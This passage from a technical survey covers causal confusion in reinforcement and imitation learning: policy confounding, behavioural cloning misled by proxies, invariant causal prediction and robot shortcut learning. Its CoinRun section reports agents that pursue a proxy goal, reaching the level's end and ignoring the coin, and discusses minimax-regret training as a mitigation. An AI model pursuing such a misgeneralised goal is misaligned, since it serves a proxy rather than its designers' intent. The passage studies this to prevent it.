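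A small replay buffer fails because it soon contains only experience from the latest, nearly identical policies. In the T-Maze, DQN worked with the small buffer if it kept choosing 10% of its actions at random.

Random actions help only if they produce the informative cases often enough. If a coin toss replaced the greenhouse controller's choice on 20% of days, dry soil would go unwatered on only about 11 days in 1,000, and the average reward would fall from 0.55 to 0.52. Key2Door is probably an extreme case of the same problem. In a slightly different version, an agent that picks the better of two actions 90% of the time has the key on 99.9% of its visits to the far end.

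That figure comes from a follow-up by Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, which traces part of PPO's failure to an implementation detail. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an action more likely in proportion to some measure of how good it was. This can be its long-run value Q, or its advantage, which is Q minus the average value V of the represented state. Suau shows that the advantage equals

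Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)) = [1 − P^π(s, a | Φ(s))] · [Q(s, a) − average Q of the other pairs]

where the other pairs are all other combinations of state and action with the same Φ. The first factor is small for a combination that the agent meets constantly and close to 1 for a rare one. The table shows the effect at the far end of the corridor for a representation that contains only location. Moving right opens the door if the agent has the key.

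| Probability of the best action | Probability of having the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The corresponding Q-values are always 1 and 0, so an agent trained on Q keeps reinforcing the habit of moving right. If the agent is trained on advantages instead, the routine case soon has almost no effect on training, while a rare visit without the key has a large effect.

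In the same three grid worlds, PPO trained on advantages performed well in both the training and test versions, whereas PPO trained on Q-values failed in the test versions. Most implementations of PPO already use advantages, but they rescale them within each batch, which removes this benefit. When Suau restored the rescaling, the test failures returned. Larger batches also helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the T-Maze.

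All of this evidence comes from grids designed to show the problem, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks. However, *Bad Habits* cites earlier signs of policy confounding in larger environments. Some agents had learned to time their actions by a game's clock or by clouds in the background, and others had memorised sequences of moves in Atari games.

### How this fits with unconfounded online learning

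Policy confounding is compatible with Schulte and Poupart's argument that an agent learning from its own actions has unconfounded data, because the two results are about different interventions.

Suppose the T-Maze agent is on the upper path, one step from the green goal. Its next move depends only on its location, which it observes, so no hidden common cause links the move to the reward:

P(R | A, L) = P(R | do(A), L)

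The agent correctly estimates that moving to the green goal earns 1, but this estimate averages over the signals that lead the agent to this location, and its earlier moves determine which signals those are. When ice puts the agent there, either signal is possible, and the relevant quantity is P(R | do(A), do(L)). The estimated effect of the move was right in every situation the agent used to meet, but location was a sufficient feature only on the paths it used to take.

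The greenhouse controller's estimates are also correct for the situations it encounters. If a designer then dropped the soil reading because it predicted nothing, a new controller trained on the same records would estimate that watering lowers the reward by 0.3 and has no benefit. It would never water, and its average daily reward would be 0.50 instead of 0.55. This second mistake is ordinary confounding, because the old controller's actions depended on the missing reading. Keeping the reading would prevent this error, but the records still wouldn't show what happens on dry days without watering, because they contain no such days.

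### When seeing more makes an imitator worse

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a model to predict an expert's action from what the expert observed, then lets the model act. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses a cloned driver as its main example. One model is given images of the road and the dashboard, and a second is given the same images with the dashboard covered. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. Since braking lasts for many frames, the light is an excellent predictor of braking in the next frame, and the first model learns to brake only when the light is on. When this model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it does not brake for a pedestrian, and the model trained with the dashboard covered drives better.

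The brake light is an effect of the expert's previous action. The previous state and action influence both the light and the road scene, and the road scene determines the expert's next action. The light and the next action are therefore correlated, even though the light doesn't affect whether the expert brakes. Once the imitator takes over, its own actions control the light and the correlation changes. De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification or causal confusion.

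The experiments compared two imitators on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One imitator received the usual observations. The other also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number or as a digit drawn on the screen. Both had the same network design and the same demonstrations, and both predicted unseen expert actions almost perfectly. But the imitator that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions better than the other imitator but scored lower when it played.

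De Haan and colleagues cite another team's driving experiment that showed the same pattern without an artificial clue. The imitators drove in a realistic video game, with or without a record of the car's recent positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on expert data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
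| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The results vary widely, especially for collisions, but the lower an imitator's prediction error, the worse it drives. Testing an imitator on more recordings of the expert therefore cannot reveal the problem, because the misleading correlation holds in those recordings too.

### Removing the confusion by targeted intervention

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to search for the variables that cause the expert's actions. With n state variables, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train one network that can act as the policy for any of these sets, rather than a separate policy for each. During training, the network receives the state with a random selection of variables set to zero, along with a list of the variables that remain.

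In the next stage, the agent tests these policies in one of two ways. It can choose a set of variables, play a complete episode with it and record the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each variable contributes to the reward, and the agent increasingly favours sets with high estimates. Alternatively, the agent can find the situations where the policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do.

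On MountainCar and Hopper, both versions found the true causes. The version that plays episodes performed close to the unconfused imitator after tens of episodes, while generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains an imitator until its behaviour looks like the expert's, needed about 1,500 on Hopper. The expert-query version needed far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method that queries the expert about situations the imitator gets into. To reach similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

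For the Atari games, a separate network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Playing episodes then removed the effect of the added digit in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro, but asking the expert did not work. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

The search assumes that each variable is either a cause or not. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's variables by a random rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 for the version that plays episodes and from −140 to −165 for the version that asks the expert. They also found that they could not use independence tests on the recordings instead, because the standard algorithm's faithfulness assumption makes it unusable in their setting.

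Later methods need less interaction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with the case where the misleading variable is the previous action. Because that variable is known in advance, the method can learn entirely from recordings. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary only the state in which each episode starts. Their algorithm needs no causal graph or further expert queries, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, it never removes a true cause. They applied it to CartPole and Reacher, a simulated arm.

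Learning a reward function from human judgements doesn't avoid the problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study of three robot tasks in which people compared pairs of trajectories. The learned rewards remained causally confused even with many comparisons.

### Imitating an expert who saw more

In causal confusion, the imitator sees everything the expert used, plus some distractions, but in other settings it may not see something the expert used. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) studies the driving example from the first section, in which the human driver reacts to a tail light that the recordings omit.

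They give a binary version. Let Z be what the recordings show about the cars, L the tail light, X the driver's action, Y the reward and U a hidden fair coin. With ⊕ for "exclusive or" and ¬ for "not",

L = Z ⊕ U, X = Z ⊕ ¬L, Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

The driver always earns 1. But in the recordings, X depends only on the hidden coin, so an imitator that exactly copies P(X | Z) chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average.

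Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable if some policy, computed from the recordings alone, gives the same reward distribution in every model with the same graph. The imitator does not need to see the reward. Their criterion is a version of the back-door criterion. Delete every arrow out of the action X. The performance is imitable if and only if some set Z of the imitator's permitted inputs satisfies

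Y ⊥ X | Z

in the remaining graph, where ⊥ again means d-separation. The imitator should then use P(X | Z) as its policy. This works because

P(y | do(π)) = Σ_{x, z} P(y | x, z) · P(x | z) · P(z) = P(y)

When the condition holds, the observed P(y | x, z) can be used as the effect of the action, and copying the expert supplies P(x | z). If the imitator sees all the direct causes of the expert's action and no hidden variable affects both action and reward, ordinary cloning from those causes meets the condition. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) notes that the decision reduces to a single d-separation test, for which efficient algorithms exist.

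An imitator of the greenhouse operator that sees only the lamp fails the condition, because the path from watering through the weather to growth stays open. With the usual numbers, it can still match the operator's growth rate of 0.5 by watering as often as the operator did at each lamp reading, because the effects of sun and water add up. In the variant where moist soil helps only on sunny days, the operator gets good growth on 43.5% of days and this imitator on 41.3%. Both models have the same graph, so the graph alone does not guarantee that this imitator will match the operator.

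Extra inputs can also make imitation worse. In a second highway example, the recordings also show whether a car on the left is braking. The unseen tail light affects this braking and the driver's action, while the weather affects this braking and the reward. The left-hand car's braking is therefore a collider, and using it as an input opens a path between action and reward, as ship capacity did in the container example. In the experiment, the distance between the imitator's reward distribution and the expert's was 0.0018 when the only input was the speed of the car in front, and 0.2937 when the left-hand car's braking was added.

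If the criterion fails, the recorded data may still be enough to match the operator's results. Suppose the greenhouse log omits the weather but includes soil moisture and growth. The front-door formula gives a growth rate of 0.58 for daily watering and 0.42 for none, so a controller that waters on a random half of days matches the operator's 0.50. When the reward is not recorded, Zhang and colleagues look for a surrogate, a recorded variable that carries all the action's influence on the reward, and match its distribution instead.

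### Larger models and more data

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, found that scale can reduce causal confusion. They first trained small networks on a toy version of the brake-light problem, with one input for an obstacle, one for the brake light and three of random noise. The two informative inputs disagree only when an obstacle appears or disappears. Deeper networks learned faster to rely on the obstacle input. A linear network made no progress, although a linear rule would solve the task.

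They then trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on recordings of people playing 3D video games, from a collection of more than 8,300 hours. To measure what a model relied on, they replaced some images with images from other scenes of the same game, kept the past actions unchanged and recorded how much the predicted action changed. Larger models and more data generally increased reliance on images, except with the smallest dataset, which had about 30 million frames.

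That is good evidence against one kind of confusion, copying past actions. But the score does not distinguish useful from misleading parts of an image, so it would also be high for a model that relied on a brake light. It also kept rising when models were overfitting, so it does not track performance on new data. Past actions do have some use, because the models behaved more like human players when given past actions as input.

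Training on more robot data does not always help. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three models trained on this collection all tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of it.

Xing and colleagues explain such errors by the way the collection is put together. Within one laboratory's data, camera angle and task may be independent, but each laboratory has its own angles and its own tasks. The laboratory is then a common cause, and pooling the data makes angle and task dependent. For two equally large datasets with no angles or tasks in common, the normalised mutual information, which is 0 under independence and 1 when each variable determines the other, is

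4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies, in bits, of angle and task within each dataset. With one angle and one task per dataset, C is 0 and the dependence is complete. With four equally common angles and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and the value falls to 0.33.

In a test with a real robot arm, researchers fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained model, on two tasks, each filmed from a different angle. When they swapped the angles, it succeeded in only 20% of trials. Adding a third task filmed from both angles raised this to 75%. More variety did not always help. When they increased the number of angles in a simulation from two to ten but gave every task its own angle, another model's success rate on new combinations of task and angle fell to zero.

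The two sets of results are compatible. More data help when they include enough cases where the cause and the misleading feature disagree. Yue and colleagues' recordings contain many such cases, namely the moments when a player changes action. Data from another laboratory, with its own camera angle and tasks, add episodes but few such cases. Removing examples can be better than adding them. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. Most failures occurred because the robot had learned to associate a white background with pulling horizontally. Identifying the demonstrations that caused the failures and rebalancing the dataset raised the success rate from 44% to 84%.

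Shortcuts were still a research problem for robot models in late 2026. *PerturBot* (2026) proposes perturbing the training data to break them, and *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes models in which shortcuts based on the written instruction override what the camera shows.

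## Telling causes from proxies with several environments or with interventions

Suppose the greenhouse log records the lamp but not the weather. The lamp then predicts growth even when the learner conditions on watering and soil moisture, so it looks like a cause in every test the learner can run. More data of the same kind would not help, because a causal graph with an arrow from the lamp to growth would fit the data equally well. The learner has to see what happens when something in the greenhouse changes, such as the season or the wiring of the dashboard.

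### The rewired lamp

Suppose an electrician rewires the lamp so that it matches the weather only 10% of the time. A coin toss decides the watering, so growth is good on 80% of sunny days and 20% of dull ones. When the lamp indicated sun, the probability of good growth used to be 0.74. With the new wiring it is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

Given the weather itself, the probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.2, because growth depends on soil and weather, and the electrician changed neither. A relationship is called invariant if it stays the same when other parts of the system change. The relationship between an outcome and its full set of direct causes is invariant.

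The difference affects how well a policy performs. In the earlier variant of the greenhouse, where moist soil helps only on sunny days, watering according to the lamp gained 0.03 a day for a controller that couldn't see the sky. After the rewiring, the same policy does 0.13 a day worse than never watering. Relying on the lamp is worthwhile only if the chance that somebody has rewired it is below about 19%.

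Invariance is itself a conditional independence. Let E be a variable that records which environment each day came from, with an arrow into every mechanism that differs between environments. A set of variables S predicts growth in the same way everywhere if

Y ⊥ E | S

For the rewired lamp, the graph contains the path E → L ← W → Y. The lamp is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it alone makes growth depend on the environment. Conditioning on the weather as well blocks the path again.

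### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used this idea to search for direct causes. Their method tests every subset of the recorded variables for invariance and returns the variables common to all accepted subsets.

The table applies the method to four versions of the greenhouse, using a log of weather, lamp, watering and soil moisture. In the third version, only 20% of days are sunny. In the fourth, the soil drains faster, so watering leaves it moist with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9. Each entry is the probability of good growth on days that fit the description.

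| Days compared | Original | Lamp rewired | Dull season | Faster drainage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Lamp indicates sun | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Moist soil | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Sunny | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Sunny, watered | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Sunny, moist soil | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With only the first two environments, the method rejects the lamp but identifies no cause. The empty set also passes, since overall growth is 0.50 in both environments, and this makes the intersection empty. Adding the dull season rules out the empty set and soil moisture alone. Every set that still passes contains the weather, so the method returns the weather. Adding the fourth environment rules out the weather alone and the weather with watering, because watering now moistens the soil less often. Every remaining set contains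 both weather and soil moisture, the two direct causes of growth, so the method returns both. A set containing both causes still passes if it also includes the lamp or the watering, but the intersection leaves those two out.

If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes is accepted at least 95% of the time. Whenever it is accepted, the intersection of the accepted sets contains only true causes. The method therefore includes a false cause at most 5% of the time, although it may miss true ones. With a single environment, it returns an empty set.

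Peters and colleagues do not need to assume faithfulness, unlike methods that learn a graph from independence tests. They also don't need to know what changed between environments, as long as nothing changed the target's mechanism and no hidden variable confounds the target with its causes. For linear relationships, one version of the test fits a regression to the pooled data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in every environment. A learner with only one log can create environments by splitting it, for example by month. The variable used for the split must not be an effect of the target, so splitting by the size of the harvest would invalidate the test.

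When the weather is missing from the log, the method still does not mistake the lamp for a cause. After the rewiring, the lamp fails the test and the empty set passes, so the method identifies no causes. If the season also changes, every set fails, which is a sign that a cause may be missing.

### Working back from the reward

Zhang and colleagues proved that a state made of the reward's causal ancestors is a bisimulation, and they used invariant prediction to find those ancestors. They consider a family of environments called a block Markov decision process. The environments share underlying states, dynamics and rewards, but the agent's observations differ, for instance because someone moved a camera. Each observation must still reveal the underlying state. The paper treats each environment as an intervention on one observed variable.

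When the variables are given, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Collect experience in each training environment and label it with the environment's name.
2. Run invariant causal prediction with the reward as the target, and keep the variables it returns.
3. Run it again with the next value of each kept variable as the target, and add any new variables.
4. Stop when no kept variable remains to be examined.

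In the greenhouse whose soil stays moist overnight, the search traces the reward to today's weather and yesterday's soil moisture. It then finds that soil moisture depends on its own previous value and on watering, and that no recorded variable affects the weather. It ends with two state variables, weather and soil moisture.

With n observed variables there may be n searches, so each uses a significance level of α/n to keep the overall error below α. Computation is a larger obstacle, because each search tests every subset of the variables, and 20 variables have more than a million subsets. This version also assumes linear relationships.

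For camera images and other observations without ready-made variables, Zhang and colleagues train neural networks instead. One encoder, φ, extracts features that should be the same in all environments, and a second encoder extracts whatever is specific to one environment. Each part has its own model of how it changes, and a decoder combines them to predict the next observation. The reward model uses only the shared features. A classifier tries to guess the environment from those features, and φ learns to make the classifier as uncertain as possible. The complete objective to minimise is

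J = J_D + α_R J_R − α_C H

where J_D is the error in predicting the next observation, J_R is the error in predicting the reward and H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the classifier's guess. The two α's set the relative weights.

### Interventions on the causes themselves

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues require that interventions not change the reward's ancestors. Otherwise the underlying dynamics differ between environments, and the selected variables no longer form one bisimulation for all of them. In a cloudy season, for example, weather and soil are still the right variables to keep, but a model that expects sun on half of all days is wrong.

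This requirement conflicts with what the variable search needs. If no intervention targets the reward's ancestors, the reward has the same distribution in every environment, so the empty set passes and the search returns nothing, as it did for the original and rewired greenhouse. This does not hold if the agent behaves differently or starts from different states in different environments, because the ancestors then vary without any change in their mechanisms. The paper's linear experiment changed the noise in all three state variables, including the two that the method was supposed to keep.

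The neural version needs training environments that differ only in appearance. If one environment is sunnier than another, the classifier can use the weather to predict the environment, so the objective favors a φ that discards the weather even though it affects the reward. The variable search, by contrast, needs variation in the causes as well as in appearance.

Neither version can determine whether a variable that never changes during training belongs in the abstraction. Abstractions with and without it fit the training environments equally well, but only the one without it is safe if the variable starts to vary later.

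The linear experiment had three variables, and the third was a noisy copy of the second's previous value. Trained on three environments, the search kept only the first two variables. When the researchers set the third variable to new values, a predictor that used the first two had no generalisation error, while the error of a predictor that used all three grew with the size of the change.

The neural version was tested on Cheetah Run, a simulated running robot, with two background colours for training and two new ones for evaluation. Its prediction error was lower than when the same method was trained on one background, and lower than an ordinary model's when trained on the pooled data. It also outperformed invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features for which the same predictor is best in every environment. In an imitation task with new camera angles, every method's error increased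 during training, but the neural version's increased more slowly.

The most direct test of a spurious feature used a task in which a cart has to swing a pole upright. The researchers added a copy of one state variable, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other, and added noise to the original, so the copy was the cleaner signal. In the test environment, the multiplier was 3. The new method had a much smaller gap between training and test performance than soft actor-critic trained on both environments. The results are encouraging, but in each experiment the researchers changed one feature that they had chosen and knew to be irrelevant.

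### When a hidden cause links parts of the state

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) studies a single training environment in which a hidden cause makes parts of the state dependent. In its driving example, brightness and traffic density do not affect each other, but daily human activity makes traffic heavy by day and light at night. A car trained under these conditions may fail when a special event brings heavy traffic at night.

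Their model is a state-confounded Markov decision process. At each step, a hidden variable c_t influences the components of the next state:

s^i_{t+1} ~ P^i( · | s_t, a_t, c_t)

The reward does not depend directly on c_t. Ding and colleagues call c_t a confounder, although it links parts of the state to each other and need not affect the recorded action. In their robust version, the goal is to find the policy with the best worst-case reward when the distribution of c_t can change by a limited amount.

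Standard robust reinforcement learning instead allows the transition probabilities to change in any direction by up to a fixed distance. A small distance excludes heavy traffic at night, while a large one includes many impossible situations. Ding and colleagues prove that when the hidden distribution can change by more than half of the maximum, the standard approach loses at least T/8 of a maximum possible reward of T over T steps on some problems, whatever distance it uses.

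The learning algorithm has no access to the hidden variable, so it approximates a change in it by altering states:

1. Choose a state s_t from recorded experience and a random component i.
2. Among other recorded states, find the state s_k with the largest ratio (s_t^i − s_k^i)² / Σ_{j≠i} (s_t^j − s_k^j)². This state differs strongly in component i and is similar elsewhere.
3. Replace s_t^i with s_k^i.
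4. Predict the reward and next state with a learned model that has a penalty on the number of causal arrows.
5. Train the policy on a mixture of real and altered experience.

In a greenhouse log that records both weather and a lamp, the algorithm could take a sunny day when the lamp indicated sun and replace that reading with the opposite one from another sunny day. The policy would then see many sunny days with a wrong lamp reading. The learned model predicts the growth on these days, so the method works only if that model has learned to ignore the lamp. If the lamp had always matched the weather in the data, the penalty on arrows could remove the arrow from either one.

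The tests covered four driving tasks and four robot-arm tasks. In the Lift task, according to Ding and colleagues' project page, red blocks were always on the right and green blocks on the left during training, and the test swapped the sides. In the Door task, a low handle always came with a nearby door and a high handle with a distant one during training, but not in the test. The table gives rewards in the changed environments as a fraction of soft actor-critic's reward in the original ones.

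| Task | Soft actor-critic | Best of six other methods | State-altering method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Behavior | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| CarType | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Lift | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Stack | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Wipe | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Door | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

In the original environments, the new method scored between 0.92 and 1.06, so making it robust reduced performance only slightly. Both main parts of the method contributed. On Behavior, removing the altered states lowered the score from 1.02 to 0.66, and removing the causal graph lowered it to 0.51. The method worked when it altered between 20% and 70% of the data, but altering more than 80% harmed performance in both kinds of environment.

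These gains are large, but the tests suit the method well because each one recombines parts of familiar states. Swapping components can also break real causal relations, for example by pairing a robot's joint angles with a hand position those angles can't produce. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they tested only states with few dimensions.

### Deconfounded state abstraction

In *DSAP*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026; not the team that designed CDL) consider agents that receive a new goal for each task. A hidden property, such as an object's shape, can affect both the state and the goal, so an agent that learned to lift cubes may fail with a sphere.

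DSAP stands for deconfounded state abstraction for policy learning. It learns a causal graph G of the dynamics by regression, with penalties on extra arrows and on loops, and uses this graph in place of the hidden property. One network combines the state with the graph to produce an abstract state, and the policy receives that state, the graph and the goal. Both steps average over several sampled graphs, following

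P(a | do(s_ab)) = Σ_G P(a | s_ab, G) · P(G)

where s_ab is the abstract state. This has the form of a back-door adjustment with the graph as the adjustment variable.

| Success rate after the change | Lift: cube becomes sphere | Wipe: more friction | Stack: new shapes and colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 23.8% | 21.5% | 25.7% |
| CDL | 77.6% | 62.7% | 59.9% |
| CBM | 81.5% | 69.9% | 65.8% |
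| GRADER, an earlier method with a learned graph | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.9% |
| DSAP | 94.6% | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| DSAP with a deliberately wrong graph | 77.4% | 75.6% | 81.3% |
| DSAP without state abstraction | 69.6% | 71.8% | 58.3% |

DSAP's advantage is clearest in Wipe. In Stack, it leads GRADER by three points, but its results vary by about 11 points between runs. DSAP scores lower with a wrong graph or without abstraction, which suggests that the learned structure is useful.

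It is less clear that DSAP works by removing confounding. In the paper's graph, the hidden property z connects state and action by the path s ← z → g → a, where g is the goal. The policy observes the goal, which already blocks this path. The learned graph is also the algorithm's estimate, not a measurement of the object's shape. Averaging over sampled graphs might instead help because it makes the policy less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Like CDL, DSAP needs a state already divided into separate variables.

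### Agents that design their own interventions

If the greenhouse controller could switch the lamp, it could find out whether the lamp affects growth without observing the weather. It would set the lamp by coin toss each day and compare growth on days with the lamp on and off. Over 100 days, the difference would be close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.10. If the lamp caused the whole observed difference, the expected result would be 0.48.

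An agent in a more complex environment has to work out which experiment to run and how to carry it out. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, train the agent to do this by rewarding it for exposing errors in its current causal model. They define the best graph as the one whose prediction error L is smallest under the policy that is worst for it:

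G* = argmin_G max_π L_π(G)

In one grid world, food restores health and keys open chests. In two layouts the key is easier to reach than the food, so the agent usually holds a key when it eats. Because the food sensor is noisy, a model trained on this experience learns that keys improve health. To correct the model, the agent must use up its key on a chest and then eat.

Volodin and colleagues compare three rewards for such behaviour:

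- To test an arrow from one variable to another, the agent earns their difference. For the false arrow from keys to health, it would try to hold keys while its health is low.
- To test a single variable, the agent earns more the closer it brings that variable to a chosen value while changing little else.
- To test the model as a whole, the agent earns the model's prediction error.

Agents that acted randomly or sought only the ordinary reward found the correct graph when the layout changed in every episode, but almost never in the two difficult layouts. Agents with intervention rewards found it more often. Rewarding prediction error worked best, because the other two rewards depend on choosing the right arrow or variable to test and stopped producing good policies as the environment became more complex. But an agent rewarded for prediction error gets as much reward for noise that no model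 can predict as for a real mistake in its model. In the CDL experiments, a curious agent kept pushing an unpredictable cube for this reason.

Random behaviour is enough in principle to tell causes from proxies if some graph predicts the environment perfectly, because an agent acting randomly eventually tries everything. Deliberate interventions matter when predictions are noisy and the informative situations are rare.

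### CoinRun

Designers can also intervene on an environment by changing how it generates levels. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left, avoids obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

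In the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward. The agent had learned neither goal in a simple form. Its critic, the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it in all 114 trials, although its critic gave a high value to staying at the wall.

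Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further. Partial variation also helped in a repetition of the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), where an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them everywhere. It helped less in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner. Agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

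*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained only with coins at the end of the level still collected 59% of randomly placed ones. This share can hide the failure, because many coins lie on the way to the end and an agent can pick them up without looking for them. Langosco and colleagues therefore included a comparison with an invisible coin.

### When varied training is enough

Ordinary training on varied environments can be enough to tell the true cause from a proxy when the agent observes the cause and often meets cases where the two differ. CoinRun with random coins meets both conditions, because the agent sees the coin and loses points when it runs past it.

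*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses how many such cases training needs. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of training levels distinguishes the true goal from the proxy. A policy that behaves perfectly except in those levels loses at most α in average return. If α is no larger than ε, training that stops at any policy within ε of the best may therefore stop at one that pursues the proxy wherever the two goals differ.

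The 2% result in CoinRun shows that the outcome the theorem proves possible is not inevitable. An agent that collects 59% of random coins in passing would fail in about 0.8% of those training levels, yet this small loss was enough to change what it learned. The coin is probably easy for a network to recognise once it affects the reward. A network might need many more examples to learn a less conspicuous cause.

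When the informative cases are rare, a designer can search for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent to minimise its largest regret, where regret is how far the agent falls short of the best policy for a level. An adversary chooses levels where regret is high, so an agent that always runs to the corner of a maze soon faces mazes with the cheese elsewhere. If the agent can observe which level it is in, a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective loses at most ε on any mixture of the available levels. In grid-world experiments, current versions of this method were more robust than random sampling of levels, but did not always find such a policy. The method assumes that the designer can generate the informative levels and that the reward is correct in them. Training on varied levels may still fail if the agent's own habits keep it away from the informative situations,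 as in policy confounding.

The case for an explicitly causal method is stronger when the cause is hidden. For example, a greenhouse log might cover 2,000 days, omit the weather, and include 40 days when the lamp was rewired. In the pooled data, the lamp still matches the weather 88% of the time, and growth is good on 73% of the days when it indicates sun. An ordinary learner will keep using the lamp to predict growth. A learner given the dates of the rewiring can check the roughly 20 rewired days on which the lamp indicated sun. It should find good growth on about 5 of them, compared with the 15 expected under the old wiring.

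## Images and text, where the variables are not given

The greenhouse log has one column for each variable, and the tests described so far compare these columns. If a camera replaced the log, the controller would receive thousands of pixels a day, none of which measures weather or soil moisture.

Independence tests on raw pixels would be of little use. When the sun comes out, most pixels brighten together, so each one adds almost no information about growth once the learner knows the others. A test based on conditional mutual information could therefore drop every pixel, just as it dropped both the weather and a lamp that always matched it. A pixel also has no fixed meaning, since it may show a leaf today and a watering can tomorrow. Words have similar problems. The word "moist" can appear in a description of wet soil or, after "not", in one of dry soil. The learner therefore has to construct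 variables from the raw data before it can run useful tests.

### Why watching is not enough

Suppose a coin toss decides the watering, and the camera image shows both the weather (W) and the soil moisture (M). W and M then behave like two independent fair coin tosses. Let D equal 1 when the two differ, as on a sunny day with dry soil. D also behaves like a fair coin toss, independent of W, and the pair W and D describes each image as completely as W and M do. A learner that only observes cannot tell which pair is correct, because both fit any number of images equally well.

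Continuous variables have the same problem. Rotating two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance gives two new variables that are also independent. A learner generally needs a further assumption, for example that each action affects few variables or that some of the data come from interventions.

### Factors that an agent can control separately

An agent can use its own actions as the interventions. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) proposed that an agent learn features together with policies that control each one separately. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) developed this idea into a method called Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF). The paper illustrates the method with a desk lamp that has one switch for power and another for colour. The agent can isolate the on/off state by comparing what happens when it presses the power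 switch with what happens when it presses nothing, even if the lamp sometimes flickers by itself.

ACF's inputs are images before and after each action, along with the action taken. One of the actions, a₀, must be to do nothing. Write x and x′ for the two images, s and s′ for the true variables behind them, and s_j for the only variable that action a affects. Then

log [ T(x′ | x, a) / T(x′ | x, a₀) ] = log [ T(s′_j | s, a) / T(s′_j | s, a₀) ]

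where T is a transition probability. All the other variables behave the same way under both actions, so they cancel. The way the camera turns variables into pixels cancels too. In the greenhouse, an image of moist soil is nine times as likely after watering as after doing nothing, whatever the weather. A learner that estimates this ratio from images therefore has to find the soil.

This comparison rules out the description by W and D, because watering makes them dependent. On watered days, D is usually 0 in the sun and 1 in dull weather. But it doesn't rule out the description by M and D, since D is still a fair coin independent of M after watering. The agent can therefore identify the soil, which it controls, but not the weather.

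In practice, an encoder network turns each image into a short list of numbers, and a separate function for each number scores its possible next values. ACF trains them on three tasks:

- picking the true next state out of a batch of alternatives;
- inferring which action came between two images;
- telling the transitions of each action apart from those of other actions, with doing nothing as the reference.

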